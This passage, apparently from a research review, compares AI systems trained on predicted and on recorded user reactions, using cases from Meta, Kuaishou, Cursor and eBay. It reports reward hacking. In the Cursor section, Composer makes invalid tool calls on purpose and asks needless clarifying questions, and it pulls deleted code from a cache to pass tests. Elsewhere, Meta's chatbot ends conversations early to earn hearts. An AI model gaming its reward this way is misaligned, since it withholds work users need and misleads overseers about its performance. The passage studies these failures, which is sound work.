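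Most of the failure of Wen and colleagues' models is signal error, because people approved the wrong things. Training on predicted approval raised real approval, so the predictions carried over to people well enough. Suh and colleagues' assistant trained with a prompted simulator failed in the opposite way, as its predicted scores rose but people noticed no improvement. Collecting real reactions exposes that kind of failure, but for Wen and colleagues' models it would have suggested that training had worked.

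To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than they did after training on approval. But approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, evaluators were often unsure about the models' answers because training had not rewarded good explanations. A developer who compared the models by approval alone could have preferred a less accurate one.

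An automatic detector did not help with programs either. The team tried a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of a faulty program in the model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on the model trained for approval, although such probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

The time limits may have made the problem look worse than it would be for careful expert reviewers, and the study covered only two tasks and fairly small models. The programming reward also had an obvious gap, since it used only the two easiest tests. However, the reading task showed the same pattern with reward models trained on real human judgements. Wen and colleagues note that much of the public feedback developers use comes from untrained visitors who may spend only a minute on each judgement, less time than the study's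 evaluators had.

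## Live A/B tests of policies trained on predicted and on recorded reactions

In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Because assignment is random, the company can attribute any difference beyond random variation to the versions. Unlike recruited participants, these users are doing their own tasks, and there are enough of them to reveal small effects. A live test can expose model error by comparing predicted reactions with real ones, but it can expose signal error only if the company also measures something other than the reaction. The published tests come from companies reporting on their own products, and those companies choose which results to release.

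### Forecasting a chatbot's love reactions

Before training a chatbot against their model of love reactions, Han and colleagues checked whether the model could forecast these reactions. They had ten versions of Meta's chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the model's predictions for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in love reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests of the same versions. With only ten versions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

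The model was less reliable for single replies. Given one reply that had received a love reaction and one that had not, it scored the loved reply higher 85 per cent of the time. It probably did so partly by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give love reactions, which doesn't help to choose between two replies to the same message. Averaging over 10,000 prompts cancels out most of the individual errors, as can happen when the direct method is used on logged data. It also helped that nobody had trained the ten versions to score well on the model, so training had not favoured replies that the model overrated.

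Han and colleagues suggest using such a model to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They caution that some signals are much harder to predict, especially long-term ones such as whether people keep using the chatbot.

### Training against the forecast

The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three were trained with rewards from a helpfulness model and a safety model, both based on annotators' judgements. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted love reactions. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

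| Version | Weight on predicted love | Average predicted probability | Live love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.0221 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The extra loved replies in the training data raise the predicted probabilities well above the real rate of about 0.1 per cent, but the predicted relative changes are still roughly comparable with the live ones. The model predicted rises of 18 and 33 per cent, and the live tests measured rises of 9.7 per cent (confidence interval 0.7 to 18.7) and 28 per cent (18.7 to 37.4). Each interval includes the corresponding prediction. At these weights, there is no clear sign that training against the model made its predictions of love reactions less accurate.

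The true confidence intervals are probably wider. Han and colleagues calculated them as if every prompt were independent, but one person may have sent many prompts, and some people give hearts more readily than others. The 28 per cent rise (p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹) would remain statistically significant even with a good deal of clustering by user, but the 9.7 per cent rise (p = 0.034) might not.

The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions also tended to end the conversation and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one exchange, a user repeatedly typed gibberish and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart, since people often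 give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned this correlation, although saying goodbye early does not make a conversation pleasant.

These farewells account for little of the increase. If every reply with "bye" got twice the average number of hearts, an extra two percentage points of such replies would raise the love rate by only about 2 per cent. Most of the 28 per cent increase must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone.

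The love rate doesn't capture everything users lost. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so training against it did not encourage accuracy. They also report falls in helpfulness of 4 and 16 per cent. Bradley–Terry scores have no zero point, so the difference between two scores is easier to interpret than a percentage change. The aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that, by the helpfulness model's estimate, the baseline's reply would beat its reply in about 56 per cent of typical comparisons. Safety violations on a set of test prompts rose from 11.4 per cent to 12.8 per cent with the moderate version and 12.7 per cent with the aggressive one.

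Han and colleagues chose love reactions partly because they correlate with retention. A new user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher when the share of first-day replies that received love reactions was 10 percentage points higher. The aggressive version raised the share of replies with love reactions by just 0.028 percentage points. Even if love reactions caused people to stay, this increase would raise the odds by about 0.02 per cent, which the version's tendency to end conversations could easily cancel out.

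As a remedy, they suggest counting predicted love only for replies that the helpfulness model also scores highly, instead of adding the two scores. They expect the helpfulness model to score a goodbye highly when the user wants to end the conversation and low otherwise. They did not test this. Instead, they limited the problem by lowering the weight on predicted love.

### A high win rate and a fall in engagement

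Meta has also published a case in which the predicted reward rose and the live measure fell. *CharacterFlywheel* describes the development of chatbots that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta deployed eight new versions, V8 to V15, and ran a seven-day A/B test of each. The tests measured breadth of engagement, the average share of periods in the test week when a user engaged, and depth of engagement, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all.

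Seven of the eight versions improved both measures. V14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8 per cent and depth by 11.2 per cent. The exception, V12, left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05 per cent) and lowered depth by 2.9 per cent.

The team had calculated a *win rate* for each version, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. On user traffic, V12 had a win rate of 70.7 per cent, while successful versions typically had between 50 and 65 per cent. On internal traffic, which came from conversations with testers and content specialists, its win rate was only 43.7 per cent. The team concluded that V12 had overfitted to the user traffic behind the reward model's training data. The reward model's scores had become unreliable for V12's replies, much as they did for policies that went past the peak in experiments with gold reward models.

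The team now treats a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning. It also keeps win rates below 65 per cent and aims for 60. V13 to V15 stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again. The limit works like early stopping, but it applies to each new version, and the team then gathers fresh data and retrains the reward models.

The evidence for setting the ceiling at 65 per cent in particular is weak, because it comes from one failure among eight versions. The team also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after V12, partly to reduce an excess of emojis, and these changes could have helped as much as the ceiling did. Emojis alone do not explain the failure, because their use had also jumped in V11, and that version raised depth by 18.2 per cent.

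The reward model also does not account for all the gains in the successful versions. In V9, the team added image generation on request, and breadth rose by 1.7 per cent in an A/B test against a text-only chatbot. In V10, characters began to send pictures without being asked, and breadth rose by another 2.1 per cent, alongside other improvements.

### Annotators' preferences in place of users'

The main reward models behind these results predicted which of two replies trained annotators would find more engaging. The team used its models of thumbs-up ratings and continued conversation only to help select training examples. It kept them out of direct reinforcement learning because their biases made them easy to exploit.

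V12 could therefore have failed because the reward model mispredicted what annotators would choose, or because annotators liked replies that didn't keep users talking. A side-by-side comparison by annotators would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the team ran such comparisons only before the public launch.

The A/B tests also treated engagement as the goal. People might talk to a character longer because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop, and either would count as an improvement in depth.

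### Reward models that go out of date

The team retrained its reward models as new batches of comparisons arrived, and the successive models show how quickly older ones lost accuracy. The table gives the share of comparisons each model ranked correctly, based on annotators' judgments of the last reply in a finished conversation.

| Latest data in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
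|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model judged 72.5 per cent of September's comparisons correctly and 57.2 per cent of October's, where guessing would give 50. When annotators chatted with the characters instead of reading a finished conversation, accuracy on later batches was between 50 and 55 per cent. Adding the new data restored accuracy without harming performance on older batches. Changes in the guidelines are unlikely to explain the decline, because the team had kept them nearly constant.

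Disagreement among annotators makes a reward model's measured accuracy look worse than it is. In a separate test, three annotators judged each pair. Training a reward model on randomly chosen single judgements raised its accuracy from 66.8 to 71.0 per cent on pairs where all three annotators agreed, but only from 59.0 to 60.2 per cent when it was scored against one annotator's judgement, picked at random. A company that checks its reward model against single judgements could easily miss a real improvement.

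The lack of a zero point in Bradley–Terry scores also made it harder to choose training prompts. The team wanted prompts that its chatbot handled badly, so it first looked for low average scores. But long conversations scored lower whatever the quality of the reply, and this method selected role-play and romantic prompts four times too often. Choosing prompts whose possible replies varied widely in score worked better. Razin and colleagues' theory gives another reason to prefer such prompts, because it holds that a policy learns fastest when its own likely replies differ in score.

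Unwanted habits can also grow when the reward model does not reward them. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team had to clean up the training prompts as well.

### Advertisements written for predicted clicks

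A predicted reward succeeded more clearly in advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that rewrites an advertiser's text and offers several variations. The tool's first models were trained to imitate rewrites by a larger language model, and later also by paid writers. The team then trained a new model, AdLlama, to write text that people would click on.

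Its reward model learned from old campaigns in which advertisers had tested several texts with the same image, title and target audience. For each pair of texts, the one with the higher click rate counted as preferred. A model that predicted click rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts. Training against the predicted scores tended to make the text too long, so the objective included a fixed penalty per token in addition to the usual KL penalty.

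For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the better of the two imitation models. Click rates were 6.7 per cent higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3 per cent rather than 3.1. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.0296) but imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 13 per cent. Advertisers given AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more variations, but they did not place more advertisements.

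Several features of the design may have kept model error small. Each text's click rate averaged the reactions of thousands of people, while Han and colleagues learned from single reactions. Comparing texts within the same advertisement ruled out most causes of a high click rate other than the text itself. Jiang and colleagues also trained for a single round on old data, and advertisers could reject or edit any text before it ran. The trial did not test these features separately.

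Part of the gain may have come from advertisers supplying more variations, because Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform best and more variations give it more options. The baseline model had no training on clicks, so the trial shows that optimising predicted clicks beat imitation. It did not compare that approach with learning from clicks on AdLlama's own texts, which Jiang and colleagues propose as a next step. They acknowledge that advertisers ultimately want purchases, which were too rare to serve as a reward.

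### A reward from recorded watch time

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has tested predicted and recorded rewards in the same recommender. Its apps, Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite, have 400 million daily users. The first version, OneRec-V1, learned only from a reward model. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the second version, which added a reward based on how long people actually watched.

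Raw watch time favours long videos, because someone can spend more time on a dull ten-minute video than on an excellent short one. The team therefore compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. It groups durations *d* into buckets numbered ⌊log_β d⌋, so that with β = 2 all videos from 32 up to 64 seconds fall into one bucket. The score is

q = (past watch times in the bucket that were no longer than this one) / (all past watch times in the bucket)

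Suppose a user has watched 20 videos in that bucket and now watches a 50-second video for 40 seconds. If 18 of the earlier viewings lasted 40 seconds or less, q is 0.9. The reward is then

- +1 if q is in the top quarter of the training batch and the user did not press "dislike"
- −1 if the user pressed "dislike"
- 0 in all other cases

The rule still modifies the feedback, since it discards most viewings and rescales the rest, but it does not predict how anyone would react.

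Dislikes can make training unstable. When a policy trains on a disliked video, the usual update multiplies the change by 1/π, where π is the policy's probability of recommending that video. If π is 0.01, the factor is 100, even though there is little probability left to remove. The team limits the factor to 1/(1 − π), or about 1.01 here.

### Predicted against recorded rewards at Kuaishou

The team compared versions of the new recommender trained with the reward model, with recorded reactions, and with both. The table shows changes relative to OneRec-V1.

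| App and measure | Reward model | Recorded reactions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou: time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Kuaishou: watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Kuaishou: likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Kuaishou: comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Lite: time in the app | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Lite: watch time | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Lite: likes | +7.8% | +4.0% | +6.3% |
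| Lite: comments | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

The policy trained on recorded reactions did slightly better on time spent in the app, the measure that matters most to Kuaishou, while the policy trained with the reward model drew many more likes and comments. The reward model combined several goals, whereas the recorded reward came mainly from watch time, so these results don't isolate the effect of using predicted rather than recorded reactions. A reward model that predicted only watch time might also have led to few additional comments.

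The training examples also differed. The reward model scored videos that the new policy generated, and limited computing power restricted this to 1 per cent of users. The recorded reward covered only videos that people had seen, many of which an older recommender had picked. All three columns also include the effect of a new network architecture, so the gains over OneRec-V1 do not measure the value of either reward.

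The lead in time spent in the app is too small to rely on. The team tested the recorded-reactions setting twice, and the test not shown in the table gave +0.227 per cent for Kuaishou and +0.353 per cent for Lite. These figures differ from those in the table by 0.072 and 0.140 percentage points, more than the gaps of 0.030 and 0.050 between the two rewards. The reward model's lead in likes and comments is more reliable, because it did better than both recorded-reactions tests on both apps.

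For the main launch test, the team used only recorded reactions, to keep the system simple. Over one week, a larger version of OneRec-V2 raised time in the app by 0.467 per cent on Kuaishou and 0.741 per cent on Lite. But in a separate group that got all its recommendations from the new system, views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7 and 36.7 per cent respectively. Either the architecture or the reward could have caused the drop, and the test does not separate them. However, a reward based on viewings gives a policy no direct information about videos that nobody has watched, so it cannot correct the drop by itself.

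### Learning from the policy's own choices

The other test at Kuaishou varied the source of the recorded reactions. One version of the policy learned only from reactions to videos chosen by the older recommender. Another learned from about the same number of examples, but some were reactions to videos chosen by OneRec, including the version under test. Reactions to OneRec's choices are *on-policy* data, because they come from the policy in training or a recent version of it.

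When the training data included only the older recommender's choices, time in the app rose by 0.165 per cent on Kuaishou, but people watched 0.9 per cent fewer videos and wrote 5.0 per cent fewer comments. When the data also included OneRec's own choices, time in the app rose by 0.227 per cent, the number of videos watched by 0.7 per cent and comments by 6.4 per cent. Total watch time rose by 0.65 per cent, compared with 1.05 per cent without OneRec's choices. The pattern on Lite was similar.

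A policy trained on another system's recommendations learns which of them worked, but seldom learns about its own mistakes. If the new policy tends to recommend a kind of video that the older system avoided, the old log contains few dislikes that would correct it. Importance weighting could have corrected for some of the differences between the two systems, but the older recommender was too complicated for the team to calculate its probabilities. The team therefore gave every logged example a weight of 1, as if it had come from the current policy.

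Recent data also help when the reward is a prediction. *CharacterFlywheel* compared two copies of a chatbot, one trained on prompts from conversations with its latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, depth of engagement was 10.6 per cent higher and breadth 1.6 per cent higher for the copy trained on recent prompts. The benefit of on-policy data is therefore separate from the choice between predicted and recorded rewards, although a company that collects live reactions gets such data automatically.

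### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

The AI code editor Cursor retrained on its users' reactions every few hours. The results below predate SpaceX's acquisition of the company, which Cursor (2026) announced in August. The editor became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Bad suggestions are distracting, so the system also has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is a separate model that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had a filter with 11 inputs that hid suggestions scoring below 15 per cent. Cursor's engineers believe that this filter predicted acceptance.

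They chose to train the policy directly on recorded reactions instead. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, published in September 2025, explain the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, exceeds 0.25, so the best policy makes a suggestion only then. No part of the system has to output p. The real reward also depended on the length of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

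The update is unbiased only for suggestions from the current policy, so after each update Cursor had to release the new version and collect reactions to it. This cycle took one and a half to two hours, which was long enough to gather plenty of data because Cursor handled over 400 million requests a day.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28 per cent larger share of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the benefit was fewer unwanted ones. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The simple reward would rise from 5 to about 10.5 for the same amount of work. Better selection of when to make a suggestion could account for the whole improvement, without any change in the quality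 of the suggestions.

Cursor's engineers presented these figures as a comparison with the previous model and did not describe a randomised test. They gave no results for a version with a separate filter, so the figures cannot show whether learning directly from reactions worked better than predicting them.

### Training a coding agent on its users

In March 2026, Cursor extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands over several steps. Developers usually train such agents on simulated tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is fairly easy to simulate, but simulating the person who gives the instructions is hard and always introduces model error. They therefore added training on real sessions.

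Each cycle took about five hours. The team collected billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turned the users' responses into rewards, updated the model and ran automatic tests. If the tests showed no serious decline, users got the new version. The reward was so noisy that each update needed a large batch of sessions. Jackson and colleagues thought older data would have made learning even harder and increased the risk of overoptimisation.

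An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave the following changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and the first two reflect what users did with the agent's work. The changes are hard to assess because Cursor did not publish the number of users or any margins of error. The count of dissatisfied messages may also contain model error, because it depends on a judgement of the messages' wording.

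### How recorded feedback can be gamed

OneRec's developers argued that recorded reactions reduce the risk of reward hacking because they reflect real preferences. Training on recorded reactions did not eliminate that risk for Composer. The agent learned two ways to increase its reward without serving users better, both of which exploited the rules for turning reactions into rewards.

In one case, the agent learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the team had been discarding any example with an invalid call, so the agent could avoid a negative reward by making one when it was likely to fail at a task. If success had a reward of 1 and failure −1, for example, a task with a 30 per cent chance of success would have an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a discarded example would count as 0. An invalid call would be the better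 choice whenever the chance of success was below one half. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the example, an invalid call would then have a reward of −1, which is never better than trying the task.

Composer kept generating new sessions and could affect which of them were discarded, though discarding examples probably looked like harmless data cleaning. Gašić and colleagues had improved a telephone system by removing unreliable ratings, but they trained it on a fixed set of recorded calls, so it could not affect which calls they removed.

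The agent also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user needless clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

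The simple reward for Tab has the same structure, with 0 for doing nothing. This works as intended for Tab because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. But a programmer loses time when they ask an agent to change some code and get another question, and a reward of 0 does not account for that loss.

In both cases the agent exploited a flaw in a rule, not a mistaken prediction of how users would react. Even a perfect record of users' reactions would have left both loopholes open, because one rule discarded the relevant sessions and the other did not penalize delay. Both hacks also resemble the farewells of Meta's chatbot, since the system gained by cutting the work short or postponing it.

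Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training creates more opportunities for such hacks, because every step from data collection to reward calculation can be flawed. They argue that hacks are also harder to sustain, since real users who can't get their work done will object, and each hack then serves as a bug report. This argument is persuasive for failures that users notice and that the people monitoring the system hear about. Users' objections offer less protection when, as with the broken tool calls, the training data omit the sessions in which users had reason to object.

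An agent trained without users can also exploit loopholes in its reward. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks designed to match users' real problems as closely as possible. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature, and automatic tests determined the reward. The agent once recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. The team found the problem through automated monitoring. The announcement gave benchmark results for the new model but no new live figures on how often users kept its edits or sent dissatisfied messages.

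Recorded reactions may also become scarcer for such agents. When Cursor described its real-time training, users typically responded to a suggested edit within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result. Each reaction would then be clearer evidence of whether the finished work was good, but weaker evidence of which of the agent's many steps had gone wrong.

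## Logs and incident reports: what recorded reactions leave out

A chatbot's log records the same thumbs-up whether the reply was useful or the user was only saying goodbye. Evidence that recorded feedback can mislead in this way comes from companies' reports on their own products, studies of conversation logs, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

### Biases in thumbs and continuation data

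*CharacterFlywheel*, a paper from Meta, defines continuation as the user carrying on the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. In a small study, Meta's models of continuation and thumbs-up ratings largely agreed with its reward model of annotators' preferences. Their scores tended to rise from the seventh version of the chatbot to the twelfth, so they apparently did not predict the twelfth's poor result in its live test. The team then found four biases that a policy could exploit.

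Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, but did give one to the concrete answer that followed. Models trained on these reactions tended to give wordy answers instead of asking questions. Suppose an immediate answer gets a thumbs-up 4 per cent of the time, a clarifying question 1 per cent, and the better answer that the question makes possible 8 per cent. Asking first leads to more thumbs-ups over the whole conversation. But Meta's training optimised one reply at a time, so a policy rewarded for predicted thumbs-ups would stop asking, because the question's 1 per cent is lower than the immediate answer's 4. Cursor's coding agent, by contrast, learned to ask needless questions because its reward did not penalise them.

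Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots often say things like "thank you" and "have a good night". A policy can then raise its predicted reward by adding pleasantries or ending the conversation early, as Meta's other chatbot did when it was trained on love reactions. Continuation probably has the reverse bias, though the team did not report one. It counts a user who gets what they need and leaves as a failure, so it can reward replies that leave the matter unresolved.

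The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If users like 10 per cent of replies in one and 2 per cent in the other, a model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply. This does little harm when the policy compares replies to the same message, since they would all get about the same score. It matters more if a team keeps only training examples that score above a fixed threshold, because most of them would come from the use with the higher rate of likes. A policy could also raise its score by turning an ordinary conversation into a romantic one.

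Finally, the models relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the latest reply. A user who is already happy tends to like whatever comes next. Such a model again gives similar scores to all the replies a policy might send, which slows the policy's learning, by Razin and colleagues' result. Much of the remaining difference between the scores may be noise. Over several turns, a policy could also raise its scores by cheering the user up first, like the flattering chatbot in the decoupled approval example.

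*CharacterFlywheel* describes these biases without measuring them, so their relative importance is unclear. The team considers it an open research question how to use such reactions in reinforcement learning.

### Clicks on celebrity names and numbers

Clicks have a similar weakness. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that writes Kuaishou's notifications about videos its users might like. Mentioning a pop idol or a specific number in a notification often makes people much more likely to click. Those clicks reflect a real interest, but a language model trained to raise predicted clicks can add a name or a number that has nothing to do with the video.

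Bie and colleagues explored reinforcement learning and related methods but held them back because invented details are unacceptable in a notification. They gave no figures for how often such details appeared, so their account is better evidence of why they held the methods back than of how common the problem was.

In the deployed system, one model writes notifications in several styles by imitating successful old ones, and a reward model picks the best. The team filtered the old notifications by what people did after clicking. For instance, it dropped any notification if 40 per cent or more of the resulting views were short, which should remove many that promised something the video lacked. However, the team trained the reward model only to predict which of two notifications for the same video got more clicks. It was right 73.6 per cent of the time, ranging from 70 per cent on the hardest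 quarter of pairs to 79 per cent on the easiest.

In a live test, the new notifications raised the click rate by 14.1 per cent compared with the machine-written ones they replaced, and the number of daily users rose by 0.067 per cent. The reward model can still score a candidate higher because it contains a famous name, but the writing model does not train on those scores, so its training does not reward it for inventing one. The test did not measure whether the notifications described their videos correctly, and this cannot be inferred from a higher click rate.

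### Star ratings of translations

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tested whether asking people directly what they think of an output is safer than interpreting their clicks. They used data from eBay, which translated English product titles into Spanish and let shoppers rate each translation from one to five stars. The data included about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles.

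Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. The shoppers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' (−0.05). Shoppers gave the translated title of a packet of bean seeds an average of 1.0, while the experts gave it 4.66. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been reacting to the photograph, the product or their purchase as a whole. But the experts also agreed little with one another, with a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The mismatch may therefore be partly because titles made of keywords are hard to grade.

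Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a translation system on the star ratings. Its BLEU score fell slightly, from 28.38 to 28.19. The score was also 28.19 when they shuffled the ratings at random among the translations, so the system had learned nothing from the ratings.

Adding a reward model didn't help. Its predictions correlated only weakly (0.12) with shoppers' ratings of other titles. Training with it raised the predicted rating from 53.9 to 55.4, but left BLEU almost unchanged and increased the number of edits needed to correct the translations. The reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults, which added model error to the signal error already in the ratings.

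The team tried a simpler method, training the system to imitate only five-star translations. BLEU rose to 34.35, but it also reached 34.16 with a random selection of the same size and 34.47 with every translation. The improvement came from seeing examples of translated product titles, whatever their rating. Without the random selection for comparison, a company could easily have attributed the improvement to the ratings.

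Shoppers' searches were more useful. When a shopper types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English to find products, then translates the product titles into Spanish. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock, and clicked on a title that used "cerradura", another word for lock. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the system for using words from the shopper's query when it translated the titles the shopper had clicked. The share of query words found in the translated titles rose from 46 per cent before training to 68 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the best system trained without this reward. BLEU was 34.52, barely higher than with plain imitation.

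A title made up only of the query words would earn the maximum reward, so the team had to combine this reward with imitation. The comparison still suggests that what people write while pursuing their own goal can be more informative than a rating they give in passing. Shoppers type what they want into a query, but a one-star rating doesn't show the reason for the complaint.

### Feedback in follow-up messages

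Chatbot users likewise reveal what they wanted in their next message. In 2024, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued that this naturally occurring feedback is common and useful. They sorted it into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the same categories to label every user message after the first in 108 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS, where people were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots, and WildChat, where users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations.

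| User's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

These rates are far higher than the 8 per cent of turns in which Nam and colleagues detected positive or negative sentiment at Google. The main reason is probably the broad definition of feedback. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative feedback, though it could equally be the next step in a task that is going well. The sample is also small, and the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them. The table leaves out people who left after the first answer, whether or not they were satisfied.

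Using a model to find this feedback introduces errors. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, found only 36 per cent of the messages that the researchers had labelled as feedback, and 61 per cent of the messages it flagged were feedback.

Liu and colleagues compared feedback across kinds of request but not across kinds of people. Praise was rare, and in both collections, LMSYS and WildChat, the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read examples and found users praising the chatbot for answering inappropriate requests it should have refused. Many LMSYS users were trying to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or talk it out of its safety rules, and used praise as encouragement. A policy trained to earn praise could therefore learn to comply with harmful requests. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were on average the clearest and most demanding,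 so praise meant different things in the two collections.

### Whether training on follow-up messages helps

Liu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter chatbots, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. One method, KTO, uses only whether the feedback was positive or negative. In the others, GPT-4o mini, which was stronger than the chatbots in the logs, wrote new answers for Vicuna and Mistral to imitate. The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scored the answers on both MT-Bench and WildBench, the harder test that Suh and colleagues used.

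| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Positive and negative labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, but written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

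Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and that imitation needs no feedback. Reading the complaint improved answers to short questions but worsened answers to hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that a chatbot trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

Such evaluations may undervalue feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* found that language-model judges often miss the improvement feedback brings. The researchers planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86 per cent of these errors when asked only to improve the answer, and 96 per cent when it also saw a simulated user's correction. Feedback that said only that something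 was wrong also helped, but less.

Revisions made without feedback resolved 70 per cent of complaints from real conversations for Gemini and 26 per cent for a smaller model. With feedback, these shares rose to 89 and 53 per cent. Where only the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint, a strong language-model judge preferred that revision 34 per cent of the time for Gemini and 54 per cent for the smaller model. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seem to have influenced the judge's choices.

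The evidence from planted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong. The evidence from real complaints is less convincing because an automatic check decided whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The study gives a reason to doubt the low WildBench scores in the table, but it covers revising an answer, not training a model, so it does not show that the training had worked.

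Some complaints should not change the answer for everyone. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan, which is not evidence about the quality of the first recipe. A language model classified only 48 per cent of the negative feedback in the real conversations as applicable to other people asking the same question. A policy trained on all of it would learn some users' personal preferences as general rules.

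### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

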